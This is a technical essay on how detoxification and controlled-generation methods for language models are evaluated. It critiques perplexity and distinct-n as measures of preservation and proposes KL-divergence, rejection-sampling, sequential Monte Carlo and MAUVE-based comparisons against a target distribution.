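Researchers have continued to argue from a method's design. *DSCD* (2025) presents a detoxification method that takes its constraints from the language model's own middle layers. The paper reports better fluency and attributes it to the constraints coming from the same distribution as the original tokens. However, a shared source does not guarantee fluent text. Greedy decoding uses only the model's own probabilities, yet 74 per cent of the passages that Holtzman and colleagues generated with it ended in a loop.

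### How later papers reused the columns

Later researchers adopted the DExperts test along with its toxicity, perplexity and distinct-n columns. *Quark* (Lu, Welleck and colleagues, 2022) trains GPT-2 Large further instead of steering it during decoding. It samples continuations, scores them with Perspective, sorts them into five groups from most to least toxic, and trains the model to associate each group with its own label. A KL divergence penalty discourages the model from moving far from the original. At test time, the model receives the label of the least toxic group.

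Lu and colleagues used the same 10,000 prompts and the same kind of evaluation as Liu and colleagues, but interpreted the scores more broadly. They say perplexity and distinct-n measure language quality, which they treat as "a proxy for how much the model deviates from the original model". Scores similar to GPT-2's would then show that the model has stayed close to GPT-2. Perplexity alone can't show this, because it can stay the same as the model diverges further if the output also becomes less varied.

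The Quark paper concludes that its method keeps "a similar level of fluency and diversity compared to vanilla GPT-2". Quark's distinct-2 was 0.80, against 0.85 for GPT-2. DExperts with only an anti-expert also scored 0.80, and Liu and colleagues called this a loss of diversity, although in that case distinct-3 had also fallen sharply. Neither paper sets a limit on how far distinct-n can fall before diversity counts as lost. The Quark results no longer include distinct-1.

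The perplexity column has a more serious problem. The caption attributes every baseline except one to the DExperts paper, but some of the numbers differ:

| Result | Perplexity in the DExperts paper | Perplexity in the Quark paper |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, toxicity test | 25.45 | 11.31 |
| GPT-2, sentiment test | 29.28 | 11.42 |
| DExperts, toxicity test | 32.41 | 32.41 |
| DExperts, positive sentiment | 45.83 | 25.83 |

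The last row looks like a copying error in one digit. The change to GPT-2's perplexity matters more, because the preservation claim depends on it. Quark's perplexity in the toxicity test was 12.47, which is 10 per cent above one of the figures for GPT-2 (11.31) but less than half of the other (25.45). GPT-2's toxicity and distinct-n scores are the same in both papers, so Lu and colleagues may have used a different method to recalculate only its perplexity. If so, Quark's 12.47 and DExperts' 32.41 are not on the same scale, and the difference between them is smaller than the table suggests.

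The human comparisons fit this suspicion. Raters found Quark more fluent than DExperts in 26 per cent of comparisons and less fluent in 21 per cent, a small gap for systems whose listed perplexities differ by a factor of 2.6. A model trained by standard reinforcement learning had a perplexity of 14.27, much closer to Quark's, but raters preferred Quark to it by 28 to 18 per cent. They also preferred Quark to GPT-2 on fluency, by 26 to 19 per cent. These ratings are better evidence that Quark's text reads as well as GPT-2's than the perplexities are.

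One of Lu and colleagues' experiments tests whether perplexity and distinct-n can serve as proxies for distance from GPT-2. When they removed the KL penalty, perplexity rose only from 12.72 to 13.29, and distinct-2 and distinct-3 stayed at 0.79 and 0.83. Perhaps the penalty had been too weak to make much difference, or the model moved further from GPT-2 without it and distinct-n did not detect this. The KL divergence itself would have distinguished these possibilities. The metrics did respond to a drastic change. When Lu and colleagues trained only on the least toxic group of texts, perplexity rose to 21.92 and distinct-2 fell to 0.43.

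Papers also copied results without the conditions that produced them. The perplexity that the Quark paper lists for GeDi comes from Liu and colleagues' sampled run, whereas GeDi's developers used greedy decoding. The Quark table also omits the note that PPLM's results cover only a tenth of the prompts. Lu and colleagues introduce their own result by writing that earlier detoxification methods "generally sacrifice language quality". These include GeDi and DExperts, whose developers had claimed the opposite.

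A more recent paper, *Learning Tractable Distributions of Language Model Continuations* (Yidou-Weng, Li and colleagues, 2025), steers GPT-2 Large by estimating at each step how toxic the rest of the text is likely to be. Its figures for GeDi and PPLM match those in the DExperts paper by Liu and colleagues, but it gives unsteered GPT-2 an average maximum toxicity of 0.385 instead of 0.527. Compared with this lower baseline, PPLM's 0.520 seems to have made GPT-2 much more toxic, whereas Liu and colleagues found a slight reduction. A newer version of Perspective or different prompts could explain the new baseline. In addition, the column labelled average toxicity contains Liu and colleagues' toxicity *probability* for GeDi and PPLM.

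Yidou-Weng and colleagues describe their method's fluency and diversity as comparable to the base model's. Perplexity rose 17 per cent, from 25.57 to 29.81, and distinct-2 fell from 0.87 to 0.85. They acknowledge that the method raised perplexity by 51 per cent when applied to a model that writes image captions. They interpret low perplexity more carefully than many earlier papers did. When a rival system has both unusually low perplexity and reduced distinct-2, they flag possible *mode collapse*, in which a model keeps producing a narrow set of safe continuations. They also report nearly stable fluency scores over 1,000 tokens, which addresses one weakness of the 20-token test.

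### Preservation in recent detoxification papers

Some recent papers make more precise claims about what steering preserves. *CausalDetox* (2026), which presents a method for intervening on selected attention heads, reports that perplexity and fluency remain stable at moderate strengths, but that perplexity rises when the steering is too aggressive. A claim limited to a range of settings is easier to check than a general one. The paper also includes a separate fluency rating from 0 to 2, with instructions to ignore whether the content is toxic.

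*Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything* (2026) claims lower toxicity "at comparable perplexity". Holding perplexity comparable avoids rewarding a method that reduces toxicity simply by accepting worse perplexity. But the claim mainly compares competing methods, and two systems with the same perplexity could differ greatly in how far they have moved from the base model. The main comparison also uses only three completions per prompt, mostly at a temperature of 0.1, which leaves little variety to preserve.

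Papers can also use the same column name for different measurements. In *Projecting Out the Malice* (2026), perplexity is the detoxified model's own perplexity on held-out Wikipedia text, not another model's perplexity on its outputs. A rise means that the model has become worse at predicting ordinary writing. The fluency column contains the entropy of word sequences in the output, which detects excessive repetition but not bad grammar. Both measurements are useful, but readers can't compare them with the perplexities in the DExperts table.

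*Detoxification for LLM* (2026) reports a drop in distinct-n and attributes it to a shift towards more moderate vocabulary. It concludes from the content of the outputs that mode collapse has not occurred, and it adds an accuracy test to check whether the model retains other abilities. The vocabulary explanation may be right, but the outputs also became shorter on average, and length alone affects distinct-n. Recalculating the scores with toxic words removed and all outputs cut to the same length would show how much of the drop these two causes explain.

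## What would test preservation more directly?

Preservation means staying close to some reference, but papers on steering often do not name one. The reference could be the base model's output, human writing or the exact conditional distribution, and a system can move closer to one of these while moving away from another. For example, a detoxified model that never writes insults has moved away from the base model and web text, which both contain some, but it may have moved closer to the exact conditional distribution.

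For steering, the exact conditional distribution is the fairest reference because it has the attribute and changes nothing else. Write $p$ for the base model, $q$ for the steered system and $p_a$ for the exact conditional distribution. Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020), in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, use an identity that separates the cost of the attribute from all other changes. If every output of $q$ has the attribute, then

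$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p_a) + \mathrm{KL}(p_a \,\|\, p) = \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p_a) - \ln p(a)$$

In the example with four continuations, the system that always wrote the same permitted one had a divergence of 2.30 from the base model. Of this, 1.20 is required to satisfy the attribute, and the remaining 1.10 is damage from dropping the other two permitted continuations.

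### Estimating the divergence

Perplexity can stay level while the steered system's divergence from the base model rises and its entropy falls. Measuring the divergence directly avoids this problem, but it requires each token's probability under both the steered system, $q$, and the base model, $p$. Weighted decoding computes both at every step. A researcher can estimate $\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p)$ by sampling texts from the steered system and averaging $\ln q(x)/p(x)$ over them.

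This simple estimate is noisy. In the film-review example, the base model gave *long*, *dull* and *lovely* probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and steering changed them to 0.54, 0.07 and 0.39. The log ratio is 0.08 if the system draws *long*, 0.67 if it draws *lovely* and −1.53 if it draws *dull*, so an unlucky sample can make the estimate negative, although a KL divergence never is. *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) instead averages the log ratio over the whole vocabulary at each step, which here gives 0.21 whichever word the system draws. Adding up these exact values along each sampled text gives the same answer on average as the simple estimate, with equal or lower variance.

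They tested this on a GPT-2 model they had trained to write positive film reviews, using 512 prompts and 4,000 samples per prompt. Both methods put the divergence at 6.76 nats, a unit based on natural logarithms. With one sample per prompt, the standard deviation of the estimate fell from 0.16 to 0.11. The extra computation is modest because the model already calculates a probability for every token in the vocabulary.

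Some systems don't allow this calculation. The full version of PPLM chooses among several finished texts, so multiplying its token probabilities no longer gives the probability of the text it returns. The interface to Ada, the GPT-3 model that Liu and colleagues steered, gave probabilities for only 100 tokens at each step. Even an exact divergence doesn't measure whether the changed text reads better or worse.

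The direction of the divergence also matters. $\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p_a)$ is large when the system writes text that is unlikely under the target, while $\mathrm{KL}(p_a \,\|\, q)$ is large when the system rarely writes text that is likely under the target. For the system that always wrote the same permitted continuation, the first is 1.10 and the second is infinite, because the system never writes the other two permitted continuations.

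Infinite values are common in practice. Top-k sampling gives many texts a probability of zero, so $\mathrm{KL}(p_a \,\|\, q)$ would be infinite for PPLM and FUDGE as their developers tested them, however good the writing. $\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p_a)$ is infinite if the attribute is either present or absent and the system can produce even one text without it. A graded attribute, such as a classifier's probability, avoids the second problem. Turning off truncation avoids the first, but the test would then evaluate a different system from the one people use.

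### Setting the target in advance

Khalifa and colleagues first specify which features the text should have and how often. Their target is the distribution that meets these conditions with the smallest KL divergence from GPT-2. If every text must have a feature, the target is exactly GPT-2's distribution conditional on that feature. If only a certain share must have it, they define the target by multiplying GPT-2's probability for each text that has the feature by the same factor, chosen to produce that share, and then rescaling so the probabilities sum to 1. They fine-tune a copy of GPT-2 to approximate the target, and report how often the feature appears, how far the model is from the target and how far it is from GPT-2. The same evaluation would work for methods that steer the model during generation instead of fine-tuning it.

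In one of their tests, models had to write text that a classifier judged very positive. A baseline trained by reinforcement learning, with a penalty for diverging from GPT-2, wrote the same sentence thanking readers for supporting local journalism 4,418 times in 10,000 samples, and another sentence 3,560 times. Both sentences satisfied the classifier and neither contains internal repetition, so distinct-n calculated on one text at a time would not detect the problem. Khalifa and colleagues note that most earlier work calculated distinct-n this way, and they add Self-BLEU to compare the samples with one another. Their result also shows that a divergence penalty in training does not remove the need to measure what the trained model writes.

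A stated target also makes shortfalls visible. Khalifa and colleagues set a target of half for the share of a model's generated biographies that were about women. The share rose from 7.4 per cent to about 36 per cent (their text and table give slightly different figures), a large improvement but clearly short of the target.

In a later experiment, described in *disco*, Kruszewski, Rozen and Dymetman (2023) also measured the divergence from the target to the model. They fine-tuned the smallest GPT-2 with the aim that every text would contain the word *amazing*, which normally appears in about one text in a thousand. After fine-tuning, 57 per cent of texts contained it, and the divergence was 1.47 nats. They then sampled from the tuned model and accepted or rejected each text according to the ratio of its target probability to its probability under the model. This kept only a tenth of the texts,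 but all of them contained *amazing*, and the divergence fell to 0.08 nats. When they trained with smaller batches, the share of texts containing *amazing* seemed good but the divergence was far higher, a sign of damage not reflected in the attribute score.

Part of the 1.47 comes from texts that lack the word *amazing*. Kim, Thonet and colleagues (2024) prove in *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* that discarding a model's failed outputs lowers this divergence by exactly $-\ln s$, where $s$ is the model's success rate. At a success rate of 57 per cent, the reduction is 0.56. The remaining 0.91 would come from texts that contain the word but appear in the wrong proportions.

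### Rejection sampling as a practical reference

For many attributes, researchers can sample from the target distribution itself. Kim and colleagues show that rejection sampling from the base model gives exactly $p_a$. The table shows how much sampling this would take in tests described earlier, assuming every prompt in a test had the same success rate.

| Test | Base model's success rate | Drafts per accepted text | Divergence that the attribute requires |
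|---|---|---|---|
| DExperts, avoiding toxicity | about 97.1% | 1.03 | 0.03 |
| DExperts, positive text from neutral prompts | 50% | 2 | 0.69 |
| FUDGE, topics | 16% | 6.3 | 1.83 |
| Texts containing *amazing* | about 0.1% | about 1,000 | 6.9 |
| FUDGE, couplets | 0 of 154 | unknown | unknown |

In the toxicity test, where GPT-2 received non-toxic prompts, redrawing toxic continuations would have required about 3 per cent more sampling. This would have produced a reference set with the attribute and with GPT-2's own style and variety. If DExperts had a higher perplexity than this set, the attribute could not explain the difference. The same reasoning applies to distinct-n, human ratings and measures of meaning. The original papers compare steered text with unsteered text, which leaves open whether the attribute explains the difference.

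The reference set inherits the errors of the classifier that filters it. A classifier that mistakes African-American English for toxicity would remove it from the reference set as well, and the comparison would then hide the harm that Xu and colleagues found. The final toxicity score also has to come from a different classifier, because the filtered set gets a perfect score from the one that filtered it. For rare attributes, filtering requires too many samples to be practical. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues mention in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) that collecting highly toxic stories this way can take hundreds of thousands of samples.

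### Sequential Monte Carlo

Checking a condition one token at a time takes less computation than rejection sampling, which redraws whole texts, but it can distort the distribution. Suppose a text has two words and must not contain *bad*. The base model starts with *A* or *B* equally often. After *A*, the second word is *bad* nine times in ten, and after *B* it never is. Rejection sampling would return *A* texts about 9 per cent of the time, because it discards most of them. A system that removes *bad* from the list of possible next words still starts with *A* half the time, so it gets a perfect attribute score while returning far too many *A* texts.

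The remedy is to weight the texts. After *A*, only 0.1 of the next word's probability was permitted, so each *A* text gets a weight of 0.1 and each *B* text a weight of 1. Choosing among the finished texts in proportion to these weights approximates the right distribution. *Sequential Monte Carlo* applies the weights during generation. It extends many partial texts by one token, updates their weights, copies those with high weights and drops those with low ones. Its precision improves with more texts, but with any finite number the final choice remains slightly biased, as *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) notes for the simpler version without copying.

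The same weights could correct FUDGE. At each step, an inconsistent classifier multiplies the probability of the text by an erroneous factor, and the weight cancels the error because it is the inverse of that factor. In general, some correction of this kind is unavoidable. Kim and colleagues prove that, under a standard assumption in computer science, no efficient model that writes token by token can match the exact conditional distribution for every condition. *Syntactic Control of Language Models by Posterior Inference* (2025) explains that the exact probability of the next token depends on the expected score over all possible endings.

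Zhao and colleagues used sequential Monte Carlo to measure how close several methods come to $p_a$. This requires an estimate of $p(a)$, which is hard to get when the attribute is rare. Their procedure gives an estimate that is too low on average. If an exact sample from the target is available, it also gives one that is too high on average. A small gap between the two means the result is reliable. They steered GPT-2 Medium towards one-star reviews beginning "I bought this", and a small story model towards toxicity. The table shows three of their six methods.

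| Training method | Reviews, $\mathrm{KL}(q \,\Vert\, p_a)$ | Reviews, $\mathrm{KL}(p_a \,\Vert\, q)$ | Stories, $\mathrm{KL}(q \,\Vert\, p_a)$ | Stories, $\mathrm{KL}(p_a \,\Vert\, q)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FUDGE's classifier training | 1.01 | 0.77 | 3.24 | 2.00 |
| Contrastive training | 0.55 | 0.47 | 1.11 | 1.07 |
| PPO | 1.04 | 0.87 | 0.98 | 1.32 |

Zhao and colleagues introduced contrastive training, which teaches the guide to tell samples from the target apart from samples of its current approximation. PPO is a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm. A system that could write only 36 per cent of the target's texts (by probability), but wrote those in the right proportions, would have a $\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p_a)$ of about 1.01.

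On the stories, PPO ranked first of the six methods on $\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p_a)$ and third on $\mathrm{KL}(p_a \,\|\, q)$. It produced few texts that are unlikely under the target, but it missed more of the likely ones than the two methods ranked above it. Reporting only $\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p_a)$ would have made PPO look like the best method. Kruszewski and colleagues describe the same trade-off in training, where minimizing $\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p_a)$ tends to bring higher rewards but less diversity.

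These results test the Bayes' rule argument for FUDGE better than perplexity does, and they show that its training method can leave a substantial distance from the target. But each task used only one prompt. Zhao and colleagues also applied the training method in their own set-up, so the numbers do not measure the system that Yang and Klein published.

Some evidence suggests that distance from the target distribution matters to users. Loula, LeBrun and colleagues (2025), in *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo*, compared methods on Python code, database queries, molecule design and inferring goals. The methods that performed best also came closest to the target distribution. The link may be weaker for open-ended writing, where success is harder to define.

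The computation required depends on how many partial texts the method needs. Lew, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs*, describe it as close to that of beam search. *Sampling for Quality* (2026) points out that guides like those of Zhao and colleagues also require extra neural networks. Recent work still defines control as sampling from a conditional distribution. One example is *Grammar Control for Language Learning with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026), which applies the approach to small models. Texts from the same run can share copied beginnings, so a fair test of diversity should draw each output from a separate run.

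### MAUVE

If the token probabilities are unavailable, researchers can compare two collections of text instead. Pillutla and colleagues designed MAUVE to compare machine text with human text in this way. They convert each text into an embedding with GPT-2 Large, then sort all the embeddings, human and machine together, into 500 clusters. The shares of human and machine texts in each cluster form two histograms, $P$ and $Q$. Comparing them directly could give an infinite divergence if one collection missed a cluster, so MAUVE compares each with a mixture, $R_\lambda = \lambda P + (1-\lambda) Q$. Every $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 gives a point

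$$\big(e^{-c\,\mathrm{KL}(Q \| R_\lambda)},\; e^{-c\,\mathrm{KL}(P \| R_\lambda)}\big)$$

where $c$ is a scaling constant, usually 5. The points form a curve, and the area under it is the score, which reaches 1 if the histograms are identical.

Suppose that human texts fall equally into two clusters and a machine writes only texts in the first. At $\lambda = 0.5$, the mixture has 75% of its texts in the first cluster and 25% in the second. The divergence from this mixture is 0.29 for the machine texts and 0.14 for the human texts, which gives the point (0.24, 0.49). The missing cluster lowers the score, but the divergences stay finite.

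MAUVE addresses two weaknesses of perplexity, which can give repetitive text good scores and cannot detect missing kinds of text. For GPT-2 XL, greedy decoding had a MAUVE score of 0.02, pure sampling 0.88 and nucleus sampling 0.94. The decoder that produced nonsense with almost exactly human perplexity scored 0.06. Across eight combinations of model and sampling method, MAUVE's rank correlation with human judgements was 0.95 for how human the text seemed, 0.86 for how sensible it was and 0.81 for how interesting it was. All three correlations were higher than those for closeness to human perplexity, but none of the systems was steered.

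To test preservation, a researcher would have to replace the human texts with texts from the base model or, better, with texts accepted by rejection sampling. If the human texts stayed, a steered model could improve its score by becoming more like human writing and less like the base model.

The score depends on the embeddings, so scores from different embedding models are not interchangeable. When Pillutla and colleagues replaced GPT-2's embeddings with those of RoBERTa, another language model, the ranking of systems hardly changed (a correlation of 0.993), but greedy decoding scored higher and small models scored lower.

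The sample must be large enough to fill the clusters. Pillutla and colleagues generated 5,000 texts per task. With only 420 outputs, as in the PPLM and FUDGE topic tests, about 216 of 500 equally common clusters would be empty by chance, so two samples from the same model would look different. Scoring two batches of base-model text against each other shows what a perfect match would score at a given sample size.

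MAUVE can also miss a loss of variety within prompts. If each prompt contributes one text, a system that always continues a prompt the same way may fill the clusters as evenly as one with many possible continuations. Drawing several samples per prompt and measuring how much they differ in meaning would reveal the loss.

### Curves over steering strength

A single setting can favour whichever system its developers tuned more cautiously. Plotting divergence against attribute score over a range of strengths avoids this, and for an attribute that each text either has or lacks, there is a lower limit to compare with. If the attribute appears in a share $\pi$ of the base model's texts and a share $s$ of the steered texts, then

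$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) \;\geq\; s \ln\frac{s}{\pi} + (1-s)\ln\frac{1-s}{1-\pi}$$

A system reaches this limit if it changes only the shares of the two groups and keeps the relative odds within each group unchanged, as in Khalifa and colleagues' target. On the neutral prompts of the sentiment test, where $\pi$ is 0.5, the limit is 0.48 nats for DExperts ($s = 0.945$) and 0.29 for GeDi ($s = 0.86$). Any divergence above these limits came from changes that the shift in sentiment did not require. Comparing systems by this excess would be fairer than comparing their perplexities at different levels of control.

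Amini and colleagues drew a similar curve for fine-tuning. They trained 18 models with each of two ways of estimating the KL penalty, varying its strength. The lower-variance method produced 76 per cent of the models on the frontier, those that no other model beat on both reward and divergence. Comparing only one model from each method could have favoured either method.

The main drawback is repeated generation, which would be slow for PPLM at 25 seconds per continuation. A curve also reflects any errors in the metrics on its axes. If the attribute classifier labels "a masterpiece of neglect" as praise, a higher strength will seem to give more control than it does.

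### Longer outputs and prompts that need no steering

Slow drift is hard to detect in short outputs. A method that adds 0.05 nats of divergence at every token adds only 1 nat over a 20-token continuation, but 4 nats over 80 tokens and 50 over 1,000. Exact conditioning on a single attribute of the whole text adds a fixed total, $-\ln p(a)$, however long the text is. Plotting Amini and colleagues' exact per-step values by position would show whether a method keeps steering after the text has met the condition. Longer texts take more computation to generate and tire human judges, so evaluation has to rely more on automatic measures. MAUVE is of some use here because its scores fell steadily as outputs grew longer, whereas closeness to human perplexity did not change consistently.

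Another useful test is to apply the control method to prompts that hardly need it. If 999 in 1,000 continuations of a recipe are already harmless, exact detoxification gives a KL divergence from the base model of only 0.001 nats, so almost any measurable change is a side effect. Xu and colleagues came close to this test when they measured detoxified models on tweets that were already non-toxic. The test is easy to run because it needs no new judge, only prompts on which the base model nearly always succeeds. It works less well for sentiment, since hardly any prompt leads only to positive text, and it can't show how the method behaves on prompts where control is necessary.

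### The old numbers as a screen

Attribute scores, perplexity and distinct-n are still useful for deciding which settings to put through these more demanding tests. They require only the texts and an evaluator model, so a researcher can compute them for dozens of strengths in an afternoon. In Yang and Klein's tuning runs, a distinct-1 of 0.01 was enough to reject the strongest version of simple weighted decoding, without 5,000 samples or an estimate of $p(a)$. PPLM's extreme mean perplexities on sentiment were also a good reason to read its outputs.

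This kind of screen should reject only clear failures. FUDGE's couplets and Shakespeare's lines both had high perplexity for reasons other than bad writing, so a strict cut-off would discard good text. For the settings that pass, the most informative next step would be to collect a small set of rejection-sampled text for each common attribute, because people can read it alongside the steered text.
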